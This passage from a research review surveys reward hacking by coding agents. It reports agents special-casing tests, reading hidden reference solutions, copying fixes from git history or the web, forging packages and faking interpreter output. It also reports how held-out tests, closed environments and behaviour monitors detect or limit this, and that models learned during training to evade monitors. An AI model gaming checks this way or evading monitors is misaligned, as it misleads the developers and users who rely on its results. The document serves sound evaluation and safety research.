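In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) reran the LiveCodeBench tasks with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. All the cheats special-cased the tests, and no model passed a conflicting task. Ghosh then repeated 60 of the one-off tasks, on which Sonnet had cheated 22 times, adding a different sentence to its instructions in each run. Sonnet cheated 8 times when told that an AI reviewer would read the session, 6 times when told that a person would review the work, and 6 times when told "This session is recorded." It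 cheated once when told directly not to special-case the tests. Its honest passes on the original tasks did not change.

These instructions name the behaviour to avoid, or at least suggest that somebody will look for it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested how much an instruction's effect depends on its writer knowing the exploit in advance. They added an `admin/` folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks. Software logs every access to these files, so no judge has to decide whether an agent looked. They ran five models with no warning or with one of four warnings, which ranged from a general request to avoid unintended shortcuts to a ban on reading `admin/`.

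| Model | No warning | "Avoid any hacking vulnerability" | "Avoid any information leak" | "Do not access solution or test files" | "Do not read `admin/`" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

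(The column headings paraphrase the warnings.)

Explicitly forbidding a known exploit worked almost completely for three models and fairly well for GLM-5.2, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened the folder containing the reference solution in 14 of 86 runs. In one run, GLM-5.2 ran the reference solution and then reasoned that the ban covered reading the files but not running them. A developer who knows about the folder would do better to delete it than to forbid its use.

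Roth and colleagues consider the first warning the most realistic, since a developer usually doesn't know which exploit an agent will find. With that warning, the other four models still used the folder in 12% to 25% of their runs. The figures without a warning are harder to interpret because the note in the folder, as printed in the paper's appendix, describes the files but does not forbid reading them. In one final report, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The rates are lower bounds, since an agent could also have cheated in some way that the log does not record.

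*Chasing the Public Score* also found that wording had a large effect. It studied machine-learning tasks in which a simulated project's progress depends on one reported score, and the workspace contains the labels used to compute that score. Explicit wording against exploits cut exploitation from 100% of runs to 8.3%. When the user pressed harder for a higher score, the first exploit came at round 4 on average instead of round 20.

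Other parts of an agent's context can make it more likely to edit tests. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports reruns of the SWE-bench half of ImpossibleBench in which Claude models had a memory of earlier, harmless sessions. With the memory, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the tests in 68% of runs, compared with 21% without it. Claude Fable 5's rate rose only from 11% to 14%.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

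An agent that must keep submitting until the tests pass has no acceptable option on an impossible task. Zhong and colleagues let agents submit a fixed phrase that flags the task for a person and ends the run. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss in performance on the original benchmark. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Unlike the access limits, this change gives the agent an additional action, and cheating falls because that action is acceptable.

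Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested a reporting tool and a written policy, separately and together. Eight models from five companies, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, attempted nine contest problems with faulty tests that reject valid answers. Each condition had 360 runs. Agents hard-coded answers or edited the test files in 23.6% of runs with neither measure, 15.0% with the reporting tool alone, 9.7% with the written policy alone and 5.3% with both. With a single sentence in the prompt, the rate was 16.9%.

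The agents really solved 50.6% of the problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both. Gomez scored this with separately written checkers because the original tests were wrong. The 19 remaining hacks all came from two Gemini models, and 15 of them were edits to test files, which read-only files would have prevented. The rule and the tool had nearly eliminated hard-coding, which read-only files cannot prevent, so the two kinds of restriction would complement each other here. Gomez had dropped six other models because they hacked in fewer than 8% of runs to begin with, so the 23.6% hacking rate is not typical of current models.

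### Impossible tasks and ordinary ones

Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on two older benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 cheated on between 78% and 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, where most problems have an honest solution, the same models cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four in the `admin/` experiment and least often on ImpossibleBench. Cheating rates in one experiment therefore don't reliably predict the rates in another, or even which model cheats more.

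*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) started with 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, nine of which turned out to have wrong tests or tests that accept only one of several valid answers. Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded test answers in 0.7% of runs on the 145 sound problems and 44% on the nine faulty ones. The rates were 2.1% and 33% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and 0% and 22% for Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only nine faulty problems, one run changes the rate by 11 percentage points. Gabor and colleagues note that ImpossibleBench found much lower rates on its LiveCodeBench tasks for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and suggest that a model will more readily hard-code an unusual correct answer than a wrong one.

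Impossible tasks are still useful for comparing conditions, because every pass is a cheat and cheating is frequent enough to measure. But results on them are little evidence of how often an agent will cheat when it could solve the problem, and an intervention that works on them may not prevent ordinary wrong patches. An option to stop, for example, helps only if the agent notices that something is wrong, and the agent that wrote the `a == 1` patch may believe it has finished the task.

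The effect of task difficulty also differs between the two studies. Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks, and they suggest that even cheating in a large code base takes some understanding of it. Roth and colleagues found that agents used the `admin/` folder more on harder tasks, where copying the solution saves the most work.

None of these experiments trains a model, so they cannot show whether a model trained with read-only test files would turn to special-casing instead, or whether an instruction would lose its effect over thousands of rewarded violations.

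### Held-out tests and judge models

EvilGenie also compared three ways to detect cheating. Gabor and colleagues held out 30% of each problem's tests (at most ten), checked whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files, and asked a judge model to classify the final code. People reviewed the submissions that any method flagged.

The held-out tests wrongly flagged some submissions and missed others. Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks, three were rough heuristics, such as always returning 0 for large inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's heuristics passed every held-out test, and some hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests, so comparing visible and held-out scores would not identify these submissions.

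On the sound problems, the best judge models made no known errors, and GPT-5's only known error was a false alarm, so the held-out tests added little to the judge. The file checks mostly flagged harmless cases in which Gemini deleted the test script after a correct solution had passed.

This setting is favourable for a judge because the programs are short and the problem statements complete. Reviewers identified only 12 true cases among 308 submissions, but they did not read most of the submissions that no method had flagged, so their count would miss any cheat that escaped all the checks. Zhong and colleagues, who knew that every pass on their tasks was a cheat, found that Claude judges caught 86–89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on the multi-file SWE-bench tasks. One judge accepted the backward-compatibility excuse.

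EvilGenie draws its held-out tests at random from the same suite as the visible ones, so they tend to miss the same things. Held-out tests of a different kind are more useful to a developer. They take less compute to run than a language-model judge, and persuasive text in a program does not affect their results.

### Visible tests that cover more

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a suite of 30 tasks in which an agent must write a whole program, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires. For instance, one database query joins two tables, groups the rows and then filters the groups. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

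The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and an open-source agent with several other models. Nearly all came close to a perfect visible score, but Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points under three different search strategies. Weaker models had larger gaps. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

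Most of this gap is overfitting. In a typical database, the joining code and the grouping code each pass their own tests, but the grouping code cannot find columns that the joining code has produced. Zhao and colleagues found deliberate exploits to be rare, but they call the whole gap reward hacking, which is a broad use of the term because some of the gap is unfinished work.

When asked to write a C compiler, Codex ran the test programs through an existing one, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and produced a "compiler" that looks up each program and returns the stored answer. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program around the agent kept the table because it had the higher visible score. Longer searches did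 not generally close the gap between visible and held-out scores, and the worst cases often became worse.

Zhao and colleagues then strengthened the visible suite, first with tests that combine features and then with tests about as hard as the held-out ones. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the SQL database, but it rose by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. They conclude that richer tests help an agent that could already write the combined features but had no signal to do so.

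The evidence for this is limited. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine percentage points. Harder visible tests can also shrink the gap between visible and held-out scores by lowering the visible score, even if the program gets no better, so the held-out score alone would be a clearer measure of improvement.

A large test suite can also leave out a whole kind of requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler under human supervision, using a standard suite of more than 900 test programs, and the compiler passed all of them. On SpecBench's compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all its failures were invalid programs that it compiled when it should have reported an error, such as a call with too many arguments. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so it had not tested for this. The true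 gap may be larger, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests come from the suite that the developers had used to build the compiler.

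## Benchmarks rerun with closed environments and corrected tests

Coding benchmarks built from real bugs have two weaknesses. The original fix is usually still public, and the project's developers wrote the tests to check their own code. In 2026, several groups blocked access to the published fixes, corrected the tasks, or did both, and then reported new scores. Blocking access lowered some scores by as much as 20 points. Most of the test faults that the audits found had instead made scores too low, because they caused correct patches to fail.

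SWE-bench Verified has 500 Python issues that engineers screened for fairness in 2024. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in other programming languages. SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI released as a harder successor, has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. All three use hidden tests to score the agent's patch. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating on impossible tasks, but a copied fix still passes hidden tests.

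### How agents found the fixes

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured the copying for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5. A language-model auditor read all 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro, without knowing which had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known answer. The auditor found that the agent had done so in 63% of the successful runs.

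In 57% of all runs, the agent found the merged change or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the repository's own history for the later commit that fixed the bug. Among a few more direct cases, one agent found a web page that showed both the hidden tests and the reference fix, and another obtained the hidden test files and hard-coded the error message the tests checked for.

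Agents sometimes had good reason to suspect that an answer existed. One task came from a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool for JSON data. The agent could not reproduce the bug because the copy of jq installed on its machine already included the fix. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

Jain gives no error rate for the auditor, so the 63% is approximate. The models that judged cheating in earlier experiments were much less reliable on large projects than on short programs.

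### Closing the history and the network

Cursor then reran the models with two access limits. The first deletes the folder where Git keeps a repository's history and starts a new repository with a single commit, restoring the original history only for scoring. The second blocks all network connections except those to a list of package registries, from which the agent can install software the project needs.

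Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6's score changed by less than one point.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, describes similar but looser limits. It moves the history to a hidden folder in the agent's own container, where an agent that searched every folder could still find it. It also blocks five GitHub domains but leaves the rest of the web open, including any mirror page like the one Jain's auditor saw. CAIS warns that stronger models may get around these fixes. It reports no scores from before the fixes, so readers can't tell how much they changed the results.

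Two other groups removed only the commits made after the task's starting point and measured the change. At Amazon's cloud division, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, 2026) ran each model five times on SWE-Bench Pro. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares eight models on SWE-bench Multilingual, where the containers still held the reference fixes and an agent could find them through the change numbers in the task descriptions. None of the eight scored higher after the later commits were removed.

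| Study | Benchmark | What it closed | Drop in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | SWE-Bench Pro | All history and most of the network | Composer 2.5: 20.7; Opus 4.8 Max: 14.1; Opus 4.6: under 1 |
| Jain | SWE-bench Multilingual | All history and most of the network | Opus 4.8 Max: 9.1; Composer 2.5: 7.5; Opus 4.6: under 1 |
| Gupta and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro | Later commits | Opus 4.6: 6.9; Sonnet 4.6: 3.7; GPT-5.4: 3.3 |
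| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | SWE-bench Multilingual | Later commits | Opus 4.7: 8.0; Kimi 2.6: 5.0; Qwen 3.6-flash: 2.0 |

The results for Opus 4.6 conflict. On the same benchmark, its score fell by less than one point when Cursor closed both routes, but by 6.9 points when Gupta and colleagues closed only one. The ProPakistani news article *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark, found Opus 4.6 and 4.7 reading the fix from the history in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed.

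The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Gupta and colleagues' software gives Claude models a target number of tool calls, such as 50 or more, and a model that is trying to make many calls is more likely to look through the history. When they explicitly told two Qwen models to inspect the history, the scores rose 17 and 21 points above those from the cleaned containers. Jain also saw more attempts to cheat when the model was told to keep working without stopping. The size of such a drop therefore depends on the prompt and tools as well as the model, and a small drop does not show that the model would avoid looking up the fix under other instructions.

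### What the drop does and does not measure

Opus 4.8 Max passed about 55% of all tasks with a retrieved fix (63% of its original 87.1% score). Its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve fixes. Unless the limits raised its score on other tasks, it solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without the fix. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, where a frontier model solved 351 tasks with reference solutions copied from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%). So copying inflated the score by much less than the share of copied answers suggests.

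The drop in score can also reflect the loss of legitimate help. An agent without a network loses documentation and discussions of similar bugs that a programmer could read. Cursor's single-commit repository removes earlier commits as well as later ones, so the agent can no longer see why someone wrote a line the way they did. Gupta and colleagues keep the earlier commits. So does Epoch AI, whose *SWE-bench Verified* describes its own runs of that benchmark without network access. One could estimate the loss of legitimate help by checking whether scores also fell on the tasks where the auditor had seen no copying. Jain does not report that comparison, and describes the gap only as a proxy for the combined effect of closing the leaks.

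Memorization, by contrast, can inflate scores even in a closed environment, because limiting access at test time doesn't remove what a model learned in training. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark's tasks. For some tasks, each model could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2, given one phrase from a Django issue, wrote out the exact change. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word, but scores from closed runs may still be somewhat too high.

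Closing the environment also changed how the models compared with each other. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max led Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting by 14.8 points in the open environment and by 6.0 in the closed one, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two versions disappeared. Composer 2.5 ranked ninth of the 18 model configurations in the open environment and last in the closed one.

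Cursor has a commercial interest in these comparisons, but its own product, Composer, came out worst, so bias in Composer's favour is unlikely to explain the results. Cursor also promotes a private benchmark, CursorBench, as a better alternative, and evidence against public benchmarks helps that case. But the other two groups also measured drops, so the basic finding is hard to dismiss. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had also stopped using SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied from the commit history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

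### Tests that reject correct code

Suppose the developer who repaired the function f moved the comparison into a new function called `larger`, and the hidden tests import `larger` by name. An agent that repairs f correctly without creating `larger` fails. These tests check a detail unrelated to the bug, which is a different flaw from the weakness that lets the `a == 1` patch through.

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks, out of 500 in SWE-bench Verified, that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the 138 had faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

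In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of one implementation. For example, one task asks for a class-diagram tool to use Python's type hints. Its tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the description never mentions, so many valid solutions fail before any test has run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not ask for. One task describes a single bug in a routine that finds modular roots, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs. A further 5.1% of tasks had other problems.

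*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 59.4% fault rate does not carry over to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed. Even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are faulty. Three experts had screened every task before the benchmark came out in 2024.

In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it withdrew the advice in July after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents with access to the code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30%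 of the tasks are broken.

The second audit counts both correct patches that failed and incomplete patches that could pass. Correct patches failed because some tests were too strict and some descriptions omitted or contradicted what the tests required. Incomplete patches could pass when tests covered too little of the requested feature. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review chose it in 4.1%. Experienced reviewers evidently disagree about how much a test should cover. The filter also relied partly on records of failed attempts, which help find tests that are too strict but are of little use for finding loose ones.

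*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an earlier audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The range is lower partly because it leaves out tests that are too loose.

OpenAI's figures also suggest a link between bad tests and copied fixes. The best pass rate it cites on SWE-Bench Pro is 80.3%, so 19.7% of tasks failed. The two reviews found 23% and 25% of tasks broken, not counting those whose main fault was loose tests. At least 4% to 5% of all tasks must therefore have been broken in this way but still passed. An agent can pass such a task by luck or because it has seen the fix. For instance, one task's tests required a parameter that its description did not, and GPT-5.2 remembered the parameter from Django's release notes.

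Some of the passes that disappear in a closed environment may therefore be on tasks that no one could reliably pass without the answer. Closing the environment replaces an undeserved pass on such a task with an undeserved failure. The new score is lower and harder to cheat, but no more accurate on these tasks.

### Closing the environment and repairing the tasks

Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, changed both the agent's environment and the grading for the second version of SWE-Bench Pro. During a run, the agent can reach only the server that hosts its model. The containers no longer hold the fix in their history, and every patch is graded in a fresh container.

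The last step closes a gap in the old version, which ran the tests in the container the agent had just used. A scripted agent got full marks by replacing the Python interpreter with a script that prints "PASSED", without editing any source code. GenProg's patches had accidentally exploited the same kind of gap when the patched php interpreter ran its own tests.

Once the network was closed, some agents that could no longer download a software package built a fake one outside their patch. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and a model called Inkling also forged a package. All of these attempts passed in the agent's own container, so the old arrangement would have accepted them, but they failed in the fresh container. A forgery inside the patch would survive the fresh container, so Dan and colleagues also search the patches for signs of one.

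Two automated audits flagged 200 tasks as possibly faulty, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags. The instructions had to state every behaviour the hidden tests checked, without saying how the original fix achieved it. The engineers never changed a hidden test to match the instructions, and generally discarded a task if the fault lay in its tests. After they rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the old task nor the reference fix wrote a solution from the new text, and they kept the task only if that solution passed. Counting a final review of the whole set, the team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89.

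| Fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading or container | 228 | 19 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 | Correct patches fail |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct patches fail |
| Instructions give away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | The task is too easy |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Incomplete patches pass |
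| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

One repaired task asks for a scanner that lists installed Mac applications. When the scanner cannot read an application's name, the hidden test requires "Sample", but several models followed the instructions and returned "Sample.app". Once the instructions specified removing the ending, all five systems compared solved the task. In another case, the old grading script could not apply its test files if the agent had correctly updated the same file. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 runs to this fault before the repair and none after it.

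Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, despite the closed network. Gupta and colleagues had measured it at 79.5% on the original tasks, or about 581 passes. Even if it had failed all 89 discarded tasks, those passes would be only 90.5% of the new set. The other nine points must come from the repaired tasks and from differences in the software around the model, but the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed. The choice of software can matter a good deal. With the history closed, CAIS measured Opus 4.6 at 56.7% on the original tasks, while Gupta and colleagues measured it at 50.6%.

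The repairs also changed the benchmark's tasks. Instructions that spell out every behaviour the tests check are fairer, but they are easier to work from than a real bug report, which is seldom so complete. The 99.4% therefore measures how well a model carries out a precise specification.

*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, takes the same two steps. According to Dan and colleagues, it blocks a list of code-hosting sites, hides test files, and revises 102 tasks that public reports and outside audits had questioned. With the leaks blocked, one model lost 186 of its passes and gained 15 new ones. The net loss of 171 tasks would be 23 points if the run covered all 731. The 15 gains roughly indicate how many results change by chance between runs, and they are too few for chance to explain the losses. Because this comparison changes only access, it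 shows the effect of blocking the leaks. Running the revised tasks under the same limits then shows what the corrections add, whereas a single comparison between the old and new benchmarks would combine the two effects.

### Wrong patches that still pass

None of these reruns measures how many wrong patches pass. Closing the environment doesn't affect those patches, and neither does correcting overly strict tests. The second version of SWE-Bench Pro mostly discarded tasks with loose tests instead of adding tests to them. In one discarded task, the tests covered only the error handling of a new storage feature, so a version that never stored or found anything would pass. A score of 99.4% could still include many patches like that, on tasks whose gaps nobody noticed.

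Wu and colleagues collected evidence on this from 39 sources, covering tools from GenProg's era to current agents. For 33 of the sources, they recorded who could see the tests, which behaviour the tests covered, where the expected outputs came from, whether the tests ran properly, and who decided that a patch was correct. They ran no systems themselves.

The PatchDiff study examined 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. Running all of the projects' own tests, instead of only the benchmark's selection, exposed 68 wrong patches. The study also generated tests that compare each patch with the developers' fix, which found differences in 260 patches, including 45 of the 68.

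A patch can differ from the developers' fix without being wrong. The researchers read 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. If those 77 are typical, between 11% and 31% of all 877 passing patches are wrong, depending on how many of the undecided patches are correct. That range excludes any errors in the 594 patches that neither check flagged. Wu and colleagues are cautious about this extrapolation because the sample may not be representative, but even the low end is comparable to the effect of closing the environment.

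Adding tests that catch these patches risks repeating the fault that OpenAI found. SWE-ABS used the reference fixes to help generate stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. After inspection, it revised or removed the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because they depended on details of those fixes. The revised suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had previously passed, or about 20%. Some of those rejections may still be mistakes.

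Stricter checking can also leave a developer with fewer correct repairs. In a study of ten older repair tools, one filter that rejects suspicious patches reduced the number of cases where the top-ranked patch was correct from 176 to 127, while a newer filter raised it to 185.

Many of the 39 sources reuse the same few benchmarks, so their evidence is less independent than their number might suggest. Human judgment settles most of the disputed cases, but it is inconsistent. In one of the studies, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five assigned to each, and all five agreed on only 118.

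PatchDiff and SWE-ABS also rely on the developers' fix, which does not exist yet for a new bug.

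## Training experiments with test-based rewards

During training, a wrong patch that passes its tests changes the model as well as inflating its score. Several groups have changed the reward or the environment, trained a model, and measured what it learned.

### A puzzle in which every cheat edits a file

Khalifa and colleagues use an arithmetic puzzle that makes cheating unusually easy to measure. The model gets a few numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, and must combine them into an expression that equals a target, such as 57, using each number once. One file, `solution.py`, contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression. Another, `test.py`, contains the function that checks the answer. The model returns both files in full, so it can rewrite either.

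The model can cheat by making the check always succeed or by changing the target to a number it can reach. Both cheats alter something other than the blank, so comparing the files with the originals exposes them. In real repositories, the `a == 1` patch and others like it change only code that the model is supposed to change, so this comparison would not expose them.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not cheat when trained with reinforcement learning alone. When it was first fine-tuned on examples of which 1.2% were cheats, it cheated on 96% of problems after the same reinforcement learning, nearly always by rewriting the check. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always by changing the target. A read-only test file would have stopped the first model but not the second, because the target is in the file that the model has to edit. Letting the models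 return only the expression would have stopped both. Khalifa and colleagues recommend read-only tests but did not train a model with them.

They did try several other measures on the 7B model:

- **Penalty:** an attempt that passes by cheating earns 1 − p instead of 1, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.
- **Clean data:** the developer removes the cheats from the fine-tuning examples and leaves the reinforcement learning unchanged.
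- **Warning:** the prompt forbids changes to the test, in a mild or a strict wording.
- **Inoculation prompting:** during training the prompt describes the loophole and how to use it, and the developer removes that text afterwards. The model should then associate cheating with the instruction.

| Measure | Cheating | True performance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Near zero throughout | About 0.78, the highest |
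| Penalty | Under 20%, lower with larger penalties | Recovered and kept improving |
| Mild warning | Under 20% | About 0.4 |
| Strict warning | Under 20% | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Near 100% with the instruction, almost none without it | Fell early, then partly recovered |

The amount of cheating alone is a poor basis for choosing a countermeasure, because the strict warning stopped the model from solving problems as well as from cheating. Removing the cheats in advance worked best, but the developer has to recognise every cheat in the data, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for most code.

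### Why the size of a penalty can matter less than it seems

A cheat with a penalty of 0.75 still earns 0.25, while an honest failure earns nothing. Whether training discourages the cheat depends on the other attempts in the group. (The small separate reward for correct formatting makes no difference here if every attempt earns it.)

If two of eight attempts at a puzzle are correct, four are cheats and two fail, the average reward is 0.375. The cheats earn 0.25, which is below average, so training makes them less likely. On a harder puzzle with four cheats, four failures and no correct attempts, the average and standard deviation are both 0.125, so each cheat's advantage is (0.25 − 0.125) / 0.125 = +1. Without a penalty, the cheats would earn 1, the average and standard deviation would both be 0.5, and the advantage would again be +1.

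Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, training on a puzzle that the model never solves reinforces the cheat as strongly as if there were no penalty, unless p is 1. A partial penalty therefore works only on problems that the model can sometimes solve honestly. This would help to explain why Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, that adding easier problems to training can reduce reward hacking.

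The penalty also reduced cheating outside the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and LeetCode, with up to three tests visible and the others hidden. Models usually cheat on such problems by adding a special case for a visible input, which a file comparison cannot detect, so a judge model checked the solutions. The total hacking rate is the proportion of solutions passing the visible tests that the judge labelled as cheats. As the penalty in the puzzle training increased, the HumanEval rate dropped from 0.38 to 0.15 and the LeetCode rate from 0.14 to 0.03.

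The model had evidently learned something broader than how to rewrite one test file, and the penalty weakened that too. But even with the penalty, it cheated on HumanEval about five times as often as it had before any of this training, when its rate was 0.03. The judge agreed with human annotators on 86% of the unpenalised model's HumanEval solutions, so the exact rates are uncertain, though the direction of the change is probably right.

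### Three changes to training on real repositories

The Qwen Team worked with real repositories, where no single comparison finds all the cheats. Its report, *The Verification Horizon*, describes three successive changes.

The team builds training tasks automatically from changes on GitHub and keeps a task only if its tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. This filter catches tests that do not run, but not tests that check something other than what the instructions ask for. Some instructions relied on private Slack discussions that the agent could not see, and one kind of faulty test passed only if the agent reproduced a typing error.

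The team therefore had an agent inspect each task. The agent could run commands in the task's container, and it judged whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Given examples and the reference fix, it scored about 91% for clarity and 81% for matching, using human labels as the standard and a measure that counts both missed faults and false alarms. Bad tasks were much more common among those that no attempt had solved, so some of the apparent difficulty came from faults in the tasks.

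Training on the tasks left after filtering gave better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro and about the same result on SWE-bench Verified. The filter strengthens the oracle by removing its worst parts, but it adds no tests, so wrong patches that pass the remaining tests still receive the full reward.

Second, the team changed the environment by removing later commits from the repositories and switching off the network for tasks that did not need it. It then sorted a model's training runs by behaviour and compared how often each kind passed.

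| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 59.99% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Editing the tests | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the evaluation scripts | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving a solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |

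Runs that edited the tests passed less often than average, while runs that retrieved a solution passed more often. The Qwen Team concludes that cleaning the environment reduced the advantage of editing tests but could not remove solution retrieval, because agents look for solutions in ways that nobody anticipated.

The figures are weaker evidence than that reading suggests. The team reports no matching run in an uncleaned environment, so they cannot show that editing tests used to earn reward and then stopped. Agents may also edit tests mainly when they are stuck on a hard task, which would lower those runs' pass rate in any environment. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so the average over all tasks is the wrong baseline. If honest attempts at a hard task pass 20% of the time and attempts that edit the tests pass 47%, training will favour editing the tests. Runs labelled as overfitting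 to visible tests were 30% of the total and about a quarter of all successes, and all of those successes were rewarded.

The third change was the behaviour monitor, which lowered the reward when a run matched any of a list of suspect patterns. After each stretch of training, another agent reviewed a sample of recent runs, giving priority to those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team added any recurring new shortcut to the list and continued training with the updated list.

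The team then compared a model trained with the monitor to one trained without it. They call a run that passed the tests "hacked" if it triggered the monitor and "clean" if it did not. The last column shows the ordinary pass rate, which is the sum of the hacked and clean rates.

| Benchmark | Clean successes, without and with the monitor | Hacked successes, without and with | All successes, without and with |
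|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49%, 64.98% | 41.35%, 0.70% | 77.8%, 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73%, 66.33% | 23.76%, 0.84% | 74.5%, 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.43%, 50.27% | 20.61%, 0.13% | 54.0%, 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22%, 60.53% | 28.57%, 0.56% | 68.8%, 61.1% |

The monitored model passed the tests less often on all three benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have kept the other model.

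### A monitor that marks its own work

The monitor used in training is also used to determine which successes count as clean, so a model will do well on this measure whether it has stopped using the listed shortcuts or switched to unlisted ones. The regular reviews make such a switch less likely, but the reviewer is a language model and can miss things. Wong and colleagues found that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors during training, and that models more often evaded the monitors that suppressed hacking more.

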